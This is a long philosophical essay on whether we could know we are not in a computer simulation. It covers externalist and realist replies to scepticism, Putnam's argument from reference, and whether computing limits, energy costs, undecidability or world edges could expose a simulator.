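In his next case, nine out of ten apparent zebras in zoos are holograms that look exactly like zebras. Chalmers says that even if you are looking at a real one, you should be 90 per cent confident that it is a hologram. An externalist might object that a mixed zoo is unlike a simulation, where everything is fake or nothing is. Chalmers therefore changes the case so that in nine countries out of ten, every apparent zebra in a zoo is a hologram, and in the tenth they are all real. You have no indication which kind of country you live in, so you should be 90 per cent confident that you are looking at a hologram, even if all your local zebras are real. The same reasoning, applied to worlds instead of countries and tables instead of zebras, leads to 90 per cent confidence that you are a sim.

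Externalists can accept these verdicts. Most agree that one piece of evidence can defeat another, meaning that it removes the support the other gave. Seeing a zebra normally justifies believing that there is a zebra, but not for someone who learns how common the holograms are. Chalmers thinks that knowing the proportion of sims likewise defeats whatever extra evidence a real table provides. He uses this reply against the philosopher Christopher Peacocke, who holds that seeing a cube is evidence that only someone with a cube in front of them can have. Peacocke argues that this evidence, together with philosophical reasons for denying that simulated cubes are cubes, lets people know that they are not in a simulation.

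The drug and hologram cases are convincing because someone trustworthy has said how common the deception is. If you knew only that such a drug was possible, you would have no reason to lower your credence to 50 per cent. The cases therefore support the claim that known frequencies can defeat perceptual evidence, but they do not undermine Anna's reliance on her thermometer. Chalmers accepts much of this. He says that the simulation argument is crucial to his full case that nobody can know they are not in a simulation, because it turns a bare possibility into a serious one. Nobody has an estimate of the proportion of sims as reliable as the figure in the zoo case. Someone who gave a 20 per cent chance to the claim that nine in ten beings like her are sims, and otherwise thought there were none, would have a credence of 0.2 × 0.9, or 18 per cent, that she is a sim. That is too low for her to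 believe that she is one, but it is hard to reconcile with claiming to know that she isn't.

Weatherson also objects to the use of frequencies themselves. He imagines a rational woman who knows that more than 90 per cent of humanlike beings are sims. Last night she sat in a rocking chair with a vodka, watching baseball and thinking about Bostrom's argument, and stubbed her toe. Weatherson defines a "suman" as either a human who has had that experience or a sim who has not. Because hardly anyone else has ever had it, the proportion of sumans is almost the same as the proportion of sims, say above 85 per cent.

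If her credences followed both proportions, she would be over 90 per cent sure that she was a sim and over 85 per cent sure that she was a suman, and so over 75 per cent sure that she was both. But the only beings who are both are sims who never had the experience, so she would be less than 25 per cent sure that she had lived through an evening she clearly remembers. Credences can't follow the proportions for every property that a person is unsure about, and Weatherson sees no principled reason to let them follow the proportion for "sim" but not for "suman".

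Chalmers's version of the principle avoids this result because, in the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, he counts only beings whose experiences are exactly the same as one's own. Everyone in that group experienced the evening in the rocking chair, so within it "suman" means "human", and the two proportions no longer conflict. This change does not address the point about external evidence, for which he needs the zebra example.

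Bostrom has tried to settle the matter with an argument about betting. *Bostrom's Response to My Discussion of the Simulation Argument* (Schwitzgebel, 2011) includes his warning that people who bet at such "obstinate odds" would soon use up their children's college funds. A commenter answered with the example of people who believe they are Napoleon. If they all bet on it, all but one will go broke, but an externalist can correctly give the real Napoleon different advice from the others. However, none of them can tell which advice is meant for them.

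Lasonen Aarnio accepts a split of this kind between what people know and what they can reasonably believe. Her main example is Suzy, who sees under normal lighting that an object is red. A highly reliable authority then tells her, wrongly, that the lighting would make anything look red. Suzy ignores this and still believes the object is red. Lasonen Aarnio questions the usual verdict that Suzy no longer knows the colour. She argues that if Suzy's belief was safe before the announcement, it is hard to see why keeping it on the same basis would make it unsafe. The lighting is still normal, and Suzy still couldn't easily have been wrong.

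On this view, Suzy knows that the object is red even though it is unreasonable for her to believe it. Her stubbornness happens to leave her with a true belief, but a person who habitually ignored reliable warnings would end up with many false ones. Baker-Hytch and Benton, in *Defeatism Defeated*, also reject the requirement that knowledge be free of defeaters. They attribute much of its appeal to the rule that people ought to believe only what they know.

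Chalmers applies the view to simulations. Someone in base reality might know that she is not a sim, even though she also knows that 90 per cent of beings with her experiences are. It would still be unreasonable for her to believe it, and her most reasonable credence in being a sim would still be high. The zoo case is less favourable to Lasonen Aarnio's approach than it looks. In a zoo where nine zebras in ten are holograms, a visitor could easily have looked at a hologram, so her belief is unsafe and fails to be knowledge for that reason alone. In the version with ten countries, a visitor whose local zebras are all real has a safe belief, so the question of whether the statistics can take her knowledge away matters only in that version. Even then, the two philosophers disagree about whether to call her belief "knowledge", since both would tell her not to be confident.

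### If simulated tables are real tables

If simulation realism is right, having hands doesn't entail not being simulated. People can then know they have hands without knowing they aren't simulated, and closure still holds. *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (Chalmers 2003), written for the film's official website, gave an early version of this view.

Chalmers starts from physics, where a theory of photons describes how they behave and interact but not what they are ultimately made of. He infers that photons are whatever behaves and interacts in those ways. In a simulation, patterns of bits do, so photons exist there and are made of bits. The same goes for a table and its atoms. Discovering that we are in a simulation would then resemble discovering that matter is made of atoms.

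The philosopher of mind Terry Horgan thinks that a brain in a vat is wrong about nearly everything around it. On his account, experience acquaints people directly with spatial properties, and a brain in a vat attributes the same properties to its surroundings as an ordinary person does. The ordinary person may be right, but nothing around the brain has the shape or position it seems to have.

Chalmers answers by distinguishing two senses in which an experience can represent the world accurately. In one sense, an apple looks as if a primitive redness covers its surface, as it might have in the Garden of Eden. Physicists found no such quality, but apples are still red in the ordinary sense. Chalmers makes the same point about space. We seem to see a space that is Euclidean, absolute and fundamental, but the space of modern physics is non-Euclidean, relative and possibly not fundamental. The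 basketball player Michael Jordan is still over six feet tall. If our ordinary judgements survived those discoveries, they could also survive the discovery that space consists of relations between bits.

Horgan accepts a similar two-level account for colour but not for space, and says that digital properties don't meet the conditions for our spatial words to refer to them. Chalmers finds those conditions unclear. He also points out that Horgan hasn't directly addressed the arguments for realism, and would have to call a physical theory false even if it captured the world's mathematical structure and made successful predictions. This is a fair complaint, although anyone who is sure that there is more to distance than structure will accept calling such a theory false.

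Peacocke argues against the idea that space is whatever plays the role of space. He describes a two-dimensional world of sounds that can move up and down in pitch, and in which each sound affects only others close to it in pitch. Pitch then plays the role of a third spatial dimension in motion and interaction, but it isn't a dimension of space. Peacocke concludes that the role of space must also include causing spatial experiences. That threatens to make the account circular, because spatial experience seems to be defined in terms of space.

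Chalmers replies that the example concerns a merely possible world, whereas his claim is about what we should say if our own world turned out this way. If pitch turned out to have always produced our experiences of depth, he thinks we would say we had discovered what the third dimension is made of. He admits that this is less clear if pitch affects motion and interaction but not experience. He answers the circularity objection by defining ordinary space partly as what causes spatial experiences, and defining those experiences by reference to the primitive, Edenic kind of space. This works only if people can have experiences of a kind of space that exists nowhere.

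In *Veridicalism and Scepticism*, Avnur (2023) grants Chalmers all of this but argues that it doesn't help against scepticism. The sceptic says she doesn't know whether there is a table here, because she might be a brain in a vat, while the realist says he knows there is a table but not whether it is a vat-table. Avnur thinks they lack the same knowledge, since neither can say what causes their experience of a table. The sceptic could invent the word "tabby" for whatever causes table experiences and behaves as a table would. She knows that there are tabbies, so she knows as much about the world as the realist who knows that there are tables.

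A realist can answer that not knowing the ultimate nature of tables is normal in science, since people knew that there was water long before they knew that it was H₂O. Avnur replies that those people could later find out, whereas a person who can't rule out a simulation can never find out what tables are made of, because the machine could produce misleading results in any experiment on the question.

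Avnur is right that realism leaves people ignorant about what lies behind their experiences, but that doesn't mean the realist and the sceptic differ only in vocabulary. Anna wants to know whether to wear a coat, and her belief about the temperature isn't about what heat ultimately consists of. If temperature in a simulation is a real property made of bits, it can be 4 °C there, and her belief that it is can be true.

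But realism can't protect her knowledge if the simulator tampers with the thermometer, just as it couldn't make a crater real when the camera data showing it was doctored. To explain how people know things when someone could interfere with a particular reading, a realist still needs one of the accounts of knowledge that apply to ordinary thermometers. Realism removes only the assumption that a simulation, by its nature, interferes with everything.

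### Putnam's argument from reference

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1981 that the thought "I am a brain in a vat" can't be true when a lifelong brain in a vat thinks it. He reasoned that a person's word "tree" refers to trees because trees have caused her to use it, either directly or through other speakers. A brain that has always been connected to a computer has had no contact with trees, so its word "tree" refers, if it refers to anything, to whatever in the program regularly produces its tree experiences.

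The same holds for "vat" and "computer". Applied to simulations, the argument is that if I have always been in a simulation, my word "computer" refers to the simulated machines around me, and I am not running on one of those. So my sentence "I am in a computer simulation" is false. It is also false if I am not in a simulation.

The argument doesn't work for someone who entered a simulation recently. Suppose scientists connected Anna's brain to a simulation last Tuesday while she slept. She learned the word "computer" from real computers, and a few days in a simulation haven't changed what she means by it. If she now says that she is in a computer simulation, she is right. Over fifty years, her words might gradually come to refer to simulated things, but nobody has a clear rule for when that would happen.

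Chalmers defines the simulation hypothesis as a claim about lifelong simulations, so Putnam's argument still applies to it despite this limit. But a person who accepts the argument can't tell whether she is in an ordinary world or has been in a simulation since last Tuesday.

A second limit comes from words whose reference may not depend on the speaker's surroundings. Avnur notes that Chalmers relies on such words to state sceptical hypotheses. "Computer" is a plausible example, if it applies to anything that computes, whatever it is made of and wherever it is. A lifelong sim could then use the word to refer to the machine outside her simulation, and could truly say that she is in a simulation. Even if she couldn't, she might wonder whether her world depends on something else in roughly the way a video game depends on a console. It would be little comfort to her that her word "computer" doesn't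 refer to that thing.

In *Why we are not living in the computer simulation*, Lim develops Putnam's idea into an argument against Bostrom. A lifelong sim has never encountered an apple, so the simulator must have supplied his understanding of the word "apple". Lim infers that the sim isn't using reason when he thinks with that understanding, and so can't coherently think that he is simulated. This inference is weak, because children get their words from other people and can still reason with them.

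### Which reply philosophers prefer

No reply to the sceptic comes close to general support. PhilPeople's *Response to external-world skepticism* gives the results of a 2020 PhilPapers survey question that asked professional philosophers which response is strongest. The 931 respondents could choose more than one answer.

| Response | Main idea | Accept or lean towards | Chose only this |
|---|---|---|---|
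| Pragmatic | Practical considerations justify believing in an external world | 22.8% | 18.3% |
| Abductive | A real external world best explains our experiences | 22.1% | 17.2% |
| Epistemic externalist | Knowledge can depend on facts that the knower can't detect by reflection | 18.9% | 14.6% |
| Dogmatist | Seeming to see a hand justifies believing in it, without a prior argument | 13.4% | 10.1% |
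| Contextualist | The standard for "knowing" varies with the conversation | 10.7% | 7.7% |
| Semantic externalist | Sceptical scenarios misfire because of how words refer, as Putnam argued | 8.4% | 5.4% |

Another 9.5 per cent were undecided. The question asked which response was strongest, so respondents could choose one without thinking it succeeds. Simulation realism was not among the options. Elsewhere in the survey, only about 5 per cent accepted or leaned towards scepticism about the external world.

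## Whether limits on computing would expose or rule out a simulator

Philosophers who answer the sceptic usually grant that a simulator could do the computing needed to fake the evidence. Suppose Anna's world is a simulation, and the simulator wants her thermometer to read 4 °C on an afternoon when its model of the air gives 9 °C. Changing one reading takes almost no computing. But the outdoor temperature also affects her neighbour's thermometer, the gas her boiler burns and the log at the nearest weather station. Anyone who compared these records, next week or in thirty years, might notice that one didn't match the others.

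A simulator that computes all the records from a single model of the air doesn't need to check that they agree, but one that makes them up separately has to check each against the others. Ten records form 45 pairs that could conflict, and a thousand form 499,500. Shortcut simulations save computing by leaving out parts of the underlying model, so they also lose some of the agreement it would have produced.

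### Melting ice and hurricanes

Chalmers illustrates the problem in the *Online Appendices for Reality+*. If a bowl of ice melts over a day with nobody near it, the simulator may need only a simple model that gives the water's final temperature. If someone watches the ice melt, the simulator needs a more detailed model. If a camera records the melting and scientists may later study the pictures, it needs a far more detailed one.

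A hurricane is harder to simplify because it leaves traces on nearly everything it touches. Chalmers thinks a simplified model would have subtly different effects from a real storm, and that people who analysed those effects could in principle discover the shortcut. For instance, a storm surge can wash sand into a coastal lagoon, leaving a thin layer in the mud. Decades later, a geologist may drill into that layer and compare it with tide-gauge readings and photographs from the day of the storm. The simulator would have had to choose the hurricane's level of detail long before the geologist decided to drill. Chalmers adds that simulators who control which observations people make, and when, could use much simpler models.

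### Whether anyone knows how to fill in the detail

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder thinks that people who believe in such shortcuts haven't explained how they would work. In an excerpt from her book *Existential Physics* (2022), published by Literary Hub, she asks what algorithm could identify the conscious parts of a simulation, work out where they are about to look, and fill in the detail without ever producing a visible inconsistency. Nobody has written one. Her example is global climate models, which can't resolve anything smaller than about 10 kilometres. Climate scientists can't ignore smaller processes, because small differences in the atmosphere grow into large ones, so they approximate them. They know that the approximations are roughly right only because they can compare them with observations of the real climate, and a programmer who had only the simulation would have no such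 observations.

But a climate scientist wants to know what the Earth's climate will actually do, while a simulator only needs weather that nobody inside can fault. Sims can't know what a full calculation would have given, so if a hurricane turns north instead of west, they won't notice a mistake as long as all the records show it turning north. They could notice if a hurricane's wind, rain and wreckage were inconsistent, or if a long series of storms broke laws they had confirmed in the laboratory. Hossenfelder's point about small scales applies to faults of this kind. The makers of an ancestor-simulation might also have weather records from their own world to check their approximations against.

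Hossenfelder also objects more broadly that nobody knows how to reproduce general relativity and the standard model of particle physics with an algorithm on any kind of machine. She adds that a conventional computer can't compute some quantum phenomena in finite time. This second claim is too strong if the world contains a finite amount of information, as many physicists who study quantum gravity believe. Aaronson, in *Your yearly dose of is-the-universe-a-simulation*, estimates that about 10¹²² qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, could describe the entire observable universe. A conventional computer could then simulate it to high precision in about 2 to the power of 10¹²² steps, an absurdly large but finite number.

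In a 2017 comment on that post, Hossenfelder stated her position more carefully, saying that nobody knows how to simulate our observations on a computer, not that it can't be done. This version of the objection doesn't exclude any kind of simulation, but it gives a reason to doubt that shortcut simulations take little computing power. Bostrom's argument requires them to take little enough for somebody to run enormous numbers of them.

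### Detail where it matters, and repairs afterwards

Programmers already have crude versions of the algorithm Hossenfelder asks for. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, makes this point in the discussion below *[Paper] On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, a post about Birch's criticism of Bostrom. He suggests that a simulation could run coarsely and compute finer detail only when something of interest at a larger scale depended on it. Robots already estimate their position by keeping many guesses and concentrating on the likely ones, and some graphics programs concentrate on the rays of light that contribute most to a picture. A simulator could likewise store and reuse typical results for protein folding, or treat a whole cell as a statistical aggregate. It would do the full calculation for a particle accelerator, which should be easy to spot because its builders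 have made a lot of matter depend on the behaviour of a few particles.

Another participant replied that the weather does the same thing without any builders. Tiny disturbances affect where hurricanes form, and hurricanes affect people, so a cautious program might end up computing the entire atmosphere at the quantum level. One reasonable answer from the discussion is that the program only needs to draw its weather from the right probability distribution. It can pick a plausible hurricane at random without computing the disturbances that caused it, though the hurricane's effects must still agree with one another.

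Bostrom expects superintelligent AI to do this work, inventing details when the sims need them and fixing any inconsistencies. He points out that some computer games already generate a landscape as the player reaches it. If mistakes still get through, he suggests that the simulators could edit the sims' brains or rerun the simulation. He doesn't describe an algorithm for any of this, so his reply depends on the abilities of a civilization far more advanced than ours.

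Reruns do answer one of Hossenfelder's questions. In *Reversible Simulations*, the economist Robin Hanson quotes her asking how a programmer could tell that a simulated mind was about to notice a contradiction. She adds that if the programmer could predict what the mind would investigate, there would be no point in running the simulation. Hanson replies that the simulator doesn't need to predict this, because it can wait until a physicist claims to have found a deviation, or even until a journal accepts the article, and then run the simulation backwards, add more physics and try again. He expects this to take few extra resources on reversible computers, which can easily undo their own steps.

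Even without such machines, the extra computing might be tolerable. Suppose every year of simulated history contains one fault, people always discover it ten years later, and each repair works. The simulator then has to rerun ten years for every new year added, and so computes eleven years for each one kept. The people in an abandoned run would still have seen the fault until that run ended. A simulator who never checks what people have discovered can't make these repairs, so traces of a shortcut could expose a careless or indifferent simulator, but probably not a competent one trying to stay hidden.

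### Answers that are hard to find and easy to check

Another participant in the discussion of Birch's paper proposed straining the simulator's computer. People would build a system whose behaviour was very hard to compute but easy to check, and keep making it more demanding until no practical computer could simulate it.

Factoring, which means finding the prime numbers that multiply to give a larger number, shows how this might work. Multiplying 89 by 97 takes a few seconds and gives 8,633. To recover the two primes from 8,633, someone could try dividing by 2, 3, 5 and so on, and would succeed at the twenty-fourth prime, 89. If the two primes have 300 digits each, checking the answer by schoolbook multiplication takes about 90,000 products of single digits, which a phone can do almost instantly. Finding them by trying every prime in turn could take around 10²⁹⁷ divisions. Better methods exist,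 but they also need a great deal of computation for large numbers. In 2020, researchers used the equivalent of about 2,700 years on one processor core to factor a 250-digit number.

The test needs a device in our world that can factor a number in far fewer steps than the simulator's hardware would need. Running a factoring program on an ordinary computer would test little, because the simulator would only have to carry out the same steps. A quantum computer would meet the requirement if the simulator had only a conventional, or classical, computer. The mathematician Peter Shor published an efficient quantum method for factoring in 1994. Experimenters could give a 600-digit number to a large enough quantum computer and check the factors it returned by multiplying them.

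The experimenters would have to choose the number carefully. If they picked it at random, the simulator could choose two primes in advance, multiply them, and make the random-number generator produce the result. It would then know the factors without having to find them. The experimenters could instead take successive blocks of 600 digits from π until they reached one that ordinary methods couldn't factor. The simulator can't choose those digits, because mathematics fixes them.

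If the factors were correct, the experimenters could exclude a simulator that had only a classical computer, limited time and no fast method of factoring, and that did not tamper with the check. Aaronson, in *Because you asked*, says one could see this as a main scientific reason for building large quantum computers. He expects them to refute the idea that we live in a simulation like those in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, which run on classical machines and imitate quantum mechanics roughly and only when necessary. They would not exclude a simulation that itself ran on a quantum computer. The experimenters would learn much less from a wrong answer, since a quantum computer is more likely to fail because of noise than because it has exhausted the computer that runs the universe.

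The test also depends on unproved mathematics. P is the class of problems that a classical computer can solve efficiently, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check efficiently. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, but as of early December 2026 nobody had proved it.

If a practical algorithm showed that P equals NP, a simulator could use it to efficiently find any answer that sims could efficiently check, so no test of this kind would strain the simulator. A proof that P differs from NP would not guarantee that the factoring test works, because factoring might still be easy. Factoring is in NP, so a proof that it is hard for classical computers would also prove that P differs from NP. No one has proved that, so the difficulty of factoring remains an assumption.

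To test for a simulator that runs on a quantum computer, experimenters would need a problem that is hard even for quantum computers but that something in our world can solve quickly. There is no obvious example in nature. A soap film stretched between pegs often settles into a longer network than the shortest one that joins them, so although it may seem to solve the problem of finding the shortest network, which is hard when there are many pegs, it doesn't do so reliably.

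A simulator that could edit minds would not need to find the factors. It could make the quantum computer print two wrong numbers and change the result when a phone multiplied them. If someone checked the multiplication on paper, the simulator could make her misread a digit, and do the same to everyone who repeated the calculation, so nobody would discover the error. Fooling one person about one multiplication also takes far less computing than factoring a 600-digit number by brute force, so such a simulator would have little reason to do the factoring. Hanson accepts that very large computations with no shortcut would be the worst case for a simulator. If it couldn't alter the results, he says, it might have to find an excuse to kill off the physicists, change their thoughts or end the simulation.

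### The proof that newspapers announced in 2017

In 2017, popular articles reported that physicists had proved we are not living in a simulation. Their source was a paper by Zohar Ringel and Dmitry Kovrizhin on quantum Monte Carlo, a technique that replaces an unmanageably long quantum calculation with random sampling. The technique works when the contributions to the calculation behave like probabilities. In many systems, some contributions are negative and nearly cancel the positive ones. If there are 1,000,001 contributions of plus one and 1,000,000 of minus one, the total is 1, but you can't tell from a random sample of a few thousand whether the total is positive or negative. Physicists call this the sign problem. Ringel and Kovrizhin identified a physical property of certain systems that makes it impossible to remove the problem by a local change in the system's description.

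Aaronson raised four objections to the popular reading, and thought each was enough to refute it. Ringel and Kovrizhin studied only one family of algorithms, and another might simulate the same systems efficiently. More generally, nobody at the time could prove that classical computers are unable to simulate quantum ones efficiently, although most computer scientists believed it. Even if someone proved it, the simulator could use a quantum computer. And if it had only a classical one, it could spend a trillion years computing each second of our lives without our noticing.

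The paper therefore doesn't rule out any kind of simulation, and Aaronson notes that Ringel and Kovrizhin never claimed it did. Even the stronger result he imagines would rule out only a classical computer faithfully simulating quantum physics in a limited time. Some defenders of the simulation hypothesis have misdescribed the paper too. *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, an online essay by Eliott Edge and Chad Ashton Brown, says it proves that simulating a few hundred electrons would take more memory than all the atoms in the observable universe could hold. The abstract Aaronson reproduces contains no such result. The claim resembles an older observation that describing 300 two-state particles exactly can require 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) numbers, and it applies only to classical computers that store the whole description.

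### How much energy a simulated Earth would need

The astrophysicist Franco Vazza takes a different approach and asks how much energy a simulation would consume. Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, begins with a limit on the information that a region of space can contain:

I = 2πER / (ħc ln 2)

Here I is the number of bits, E is the energy in the region, R is its radius, ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. He then uses the minimum energy a computer gives off as heat when it erases one bit, kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the present temperature of the cosmic background radiation, this is about 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules.

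For the observable universe, the formula gives 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ bits. Encoding them would take 8.9 × 10¹⁰¹ joules, more than 10³⁰ times all the energy in the observable universe. The Earth alone would require 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ bits and 2.6 × 10⁵² joules, roughly the energy released by converting an entire globular cluster of stars into energy. Vazza says the simulator would need about the same amount again at every step of the simulation.

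These figures are probably too high, even for a simulation that leaves nothing out. The formula gives the most information a region could contain, and the actual state of the Earth might need far fewer bits. Aaronson calls his figure of 10¹²² qubits an upper bound, and possibly a very loose one. The minimum energy requirement applies to erasing bits, and a reversible computer can avoid much of that erasure. Vazza replies, correctly, that computers have to erase information to correct errors, but a machine that made few errors would not have to erase every bit at every step.

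The third scenario allows a coarser Earth. In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, Vazza asks how fine the simulation must be to match existing experiments. Particles with higher energies probe smaller distances, so he looks for the most energetic ones that pass through the whole planet. These are neutrinos from distant galaxies, which the IceCube detector records at the South Pole. He reduces the number of bits in proportion to area, so a grid ten times coarser needs a hundredth as many. The energy needed to set up this simulation falls to what the Sun radiates in two minutes, which he thinks a fairly advanced civilization could obtain.

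In this scenario, Vazza concludes that even a black hole, the fastest computer that physics might allow, couldn't run the simulation fast enough. According to Edge and Brown's summary, one second of the Earth's history would take geological epochs to compute. As Aaronson pointed out in 2017, the sims wouldn't notice the delay, but the simulators might run out of time. If each second took a million years, simulating a century would take about 3 × 10¹⁵ years, more than 200,000 times the present age of the universe.

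Bostrom replies that Vazza misses the point by assuming that a simulation would have to be comprehensive. He had already conceded in his 2003 paper that simulating the whole universe down to the quantum level was infeasible without radically new physics, and had proposed leaving out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior. Bostrom adds that the physics of base reality might allow much more powerful computers than ours. Even then, he thinks we would be unlikely to live in a comprehensive simulation, because the same computer could run a vastly larger number of simplified ones.

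Neutrino observations don't refute this reply. IceCube records only flashes of light in the ice, and a shortcut simulation could produce flashes of the right brightness at the right rate without simulating the rock inside the Earth that the neutrinos had supposedly crossed. Vazza allows, in a joking footnote, that a simulator could spend a modest amount of computing on fake data to keep astrophysicists busy, but he gives no reason why it couldn't do the same for the physicists at IceCube.

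In a commentary on Vazza's paper in the same journal, Edge and Brown (2026) report that he considers a simulation of only people's experiences, but dismisses it in a paragraph by saying that shared experiences would quickly require something as demanding as his simulated planet. They are right that he needs an argument for this. But they don't estimate how much computing it would take to keep everybody's experiences consistent, so their confidence that it would take far less has little more support than his claim. Vazza (2026) stood by his view on Mastodon, joking that the two sides could go on accusing each other of missing the point forever.

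If Vazza's estimates are right, a universe with physics like ours couldn't run a fully detailed simulation of the whole universe or the Earth. Nor could it run a uniformly detailed simulation of the Earth at the coarser resolution, unless the simulators could wait an extremely long time. The estimates don't rule out simulations that take shortcuts or run under different physics. Vazza accepts the second exception and finds combinations of physical constants that would make a simulation feasible, though they differ from ours by many orders of magnitude. If we are simulated, our evidence about the limits of computing may also come from the simulation. Birch has raised this problem for Bostrom's argument.

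### Undecidable questions and uncomputable physics

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, claim to rule out every simulation, however powerful the computer. They suppose that a final theory of physics would consist of a finite list of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving results from them. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent system of this kind that can express ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Faizal and colleagues infer that no algorithm could capture all the truths of physics, and suggest that the exact state of a particular black hole might be one of the truths left out. They therefore add a "truth predicate", which certifies truths that no algorithm can reach, and hold that nature contains it. Because a simulation is an algorithm, they conclude that our universe cannot be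 a simulation.

A few months later, Evan Redden argued in *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) that this confuses proving things about a process with carrying it out. His example is John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of square cells. A live cell survives to the next step if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. No algorithm can decide, for every starting pattern, whether the pattern will eventually settle down. But any laptop can run the game, because working out the next step doesn't require answering that question.

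Redden's objection is correct, so the argument depends entirely on the truth predicate. If nature contained something that no algorithm could reproduce, no ordinary computer could simulate it exactly. As evidence, Faizal and colleagues point out that physicists keep finding undecidable questions. For example, no algorithm can decide for every possible material whether there is a gap between its lowest energy and the next level up. But undecidable questions also arise in the Game of Life, which contains nothing uncomputable. The energy-gap theorem concerns idealised materials of infinite size, and a computer could in principle work out the energies of any finite laboratory sample. The paper also draws on a disputed argument by the philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose that human mathematicians can grasp truths that no computer could prove.

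Even if they are right and physics is uncomputable, the universe outside could have uncomputable physics too, as Aaronson pointed out in 2024. He doesn't expect the question to arise, because he thinks what physicists have learned about quantum gravity points towards a computable universe. A reader of his 2017 post objected that a machine that could compute the uncomputable would not be a computer in the usual sense, and what it ran would not be a simulation. Under that narrow definition, uncomputable physics would rule out a perfect simulation of our world, but not an imperfect one that reproduced only the results people measure.

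### Whether the host must be larger

Many of these arguments assume that a computer has to be larger than the world it simulates. Aaronson makes this assumption explicit in his 2024 post, reasoning that our descendants' computers would have to fit inside our universe, so the worlds they simulated would presumably be smaller than ours, needing fewer bits and operations to describe. By the same reasoning, if we are simulated, the simulators live in a larger universe and are not our descendants. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) likewise holds that a simulation built inside our universe could only imitate its laws and couldn't fully reproduce even parts of it.

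Counting possible states supports the assumption in some cases. Three switches have 8 possible settings and four have 16, so three switches can't represent every setting of four. Likewise, a computer with a fixed memory can't represent every possible state of a universe that contains that computer and anything else. It might still represent one particular state if that state were regular enough to have a short description.

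David Wolpert, a physicist and computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, showed that the assumption is not always true. In *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis* (2024), he uses a theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938. It shows that for any computable task that takes a program as input, some program performs the task on itself. For example, a program can print its own complete text without reading it from anywhere. Wolpert applies the theorem to the task of simulating a universe that contains a computer running the program. If that universe's laws are computable and it can contain a computer with as much memory as the program needs, the computer can simulate the whole universe, including itself.

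The simulated universe would then contain a computer running the same simulation, and so on without end. The simulation would have to fall further and further behind the universe it copied. Otherwise, people could find out what the computer was going to print an hour later and make it print something else. The simulation would also need more and more memory as it ran, so Wolpert's result doesn't apply to a universe that can store only a fixed amount of information. Aaronson's estimate of 10¹²² qubits suggests that the observable part of our universe has such a limit. The size assumption may therefore hold for an exact copy of the observable universe made within it, but we can't assume it holds for all possible hosts.

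Limits on computing matter much less for shortcut simulations, which don't store the parts of the world that nobody observes. These simulations could still come to need a lot of computing power if the simulated people ran simulations of their own, and the people inside those did the same. Bostrom answers that simulators could stop a civilization from using too much computing power, or end its simulation soon after it began to do so. Unless base reality allows infinite computation, he suggests, most civilizations might then be simulated ones that never run genuine simulations themselves.

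## Edges, grids and messages: signs that some simulated worlds would show

Anyone who simulates only part of a universe has to decide what happens where that part stops. In the film *The Thirteenth Floor* (1999), an example Chalmers uses in Nautilus, the simulators have modelled only Southern California. The protagonist tries to drive to Nevada and reaches "Road closed" signs. He keeps going, and the mountains turn into thin green lines.

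The driver now has excellent evidence that he is in a simulation. This is consistent with the argument from manufactured evidence, whose conclusion is only that no observation can rule out every kind of simulation. Some simulations could still have faults that their inhabitants would notice.

### What an edge would show

If a simulation ends at the Nevada border and nobody has hidden the edge, a driver who crosses the border should see something very strange, such as green lines. On the ordinary picture of the world, he should see more desert. Green lines would therefore count against the ordinary picture and in favour of a local simulation. Desert would refute the hypothesis of an unhidden edge at the border, but not a local simulation that ends in Utah, a global simulation, or one that added Nevada during the drive.

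Voyager 1, the most distant spacecraft, is about 25 billion kilometres away and still sends signals, so it has not met an edge that would stop a spacecraft or cut off its radio. But we would expect the same if the edge were a light year away.

Astronomers can see much further than spacecraft can travel. A simulator could display a picture of the sky at the edge, but the picture would have to change with the observer's position. When the New Horizons spacecraft was about 7 billion kilometres from Earth in 2020, it photographed Proxima Centauri, and the star's position against the background was visibly different from its position in our sky. To reproduce this shift, the simulator would need a model that included the star's distance, and such a model is already a rough simulation of the space beyond the edge. Chalmers suggests an arrangement of this kind, with the Earth simulated in detail,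 the solar system as needed and only a rudimentary universe beyond. People travelling outward might then find the world getting sketchier, without reaching a place where it stopped.

An edge could also be natural. Physicists can describe a space with a boundary that reflects waves, as the fixed end of a guitar string does. We would expect a natural boundary to follow a law of its own, affect light and spacecraft consistently, and lie where it does for reasons unrelated to human beings. The edge in the film looks designed. Its mountains keep their outlines but lose their surfaces, like an unfinished computer drawing. The road signs are even better evidence of design, because whoever put them there must have expected drivers and wanted them to turn back. An edge that retreated whenever astronomers built a better telescope would also be suspicious, because its position would depend on what people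 could observe.

Evidence that somebody made an edge is not evidence that a computer runs the world inside it. In *The Truman Show* (1998), a man who has unknowingly spent his life on a television set sails his boat into a wall painted to look like the sky. The edge is artificial, but his world is a physical building full of actors. A world that dissolved into green lines would be harder to explain as a building, though someone might produce that effect with a drug or with images fed to the driver's eyes.

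### Land that appears when somebody approaches

A simulator can hide an edge by generating new land before anyone gets there. Some computer games do this by calculating each hill from its coordinates and a fixed starting number, called a seed. The game needn't store the hill before a player approaches, and if the player leaves and comes back, the same calculation produces the same hill.

Bostrom says in his FAQ that this technique removes any limit to the size of the world a player can explore. That is slightly too strong, because the numbers in the calculation can become too large for the program to handle. Early versions of the game Minecraft generated land this way, but the calculation failed about 12,550 kilometres from the centre of the map and produced huge walls full of holes, which players called the Far Lands.

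Moving such a fault out of reach would take very little memory. Physicists often treat the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, as the smallest distance at which current theories make sense. A coordinate with 206 binary digits can give every Planck length across the observable universe its own number. It would be harder to make the new land agree with existing evidence about it, such as the rivers that already flow out of it. If the simulator manages this, explorers can travel as far as they like without finding an edge.

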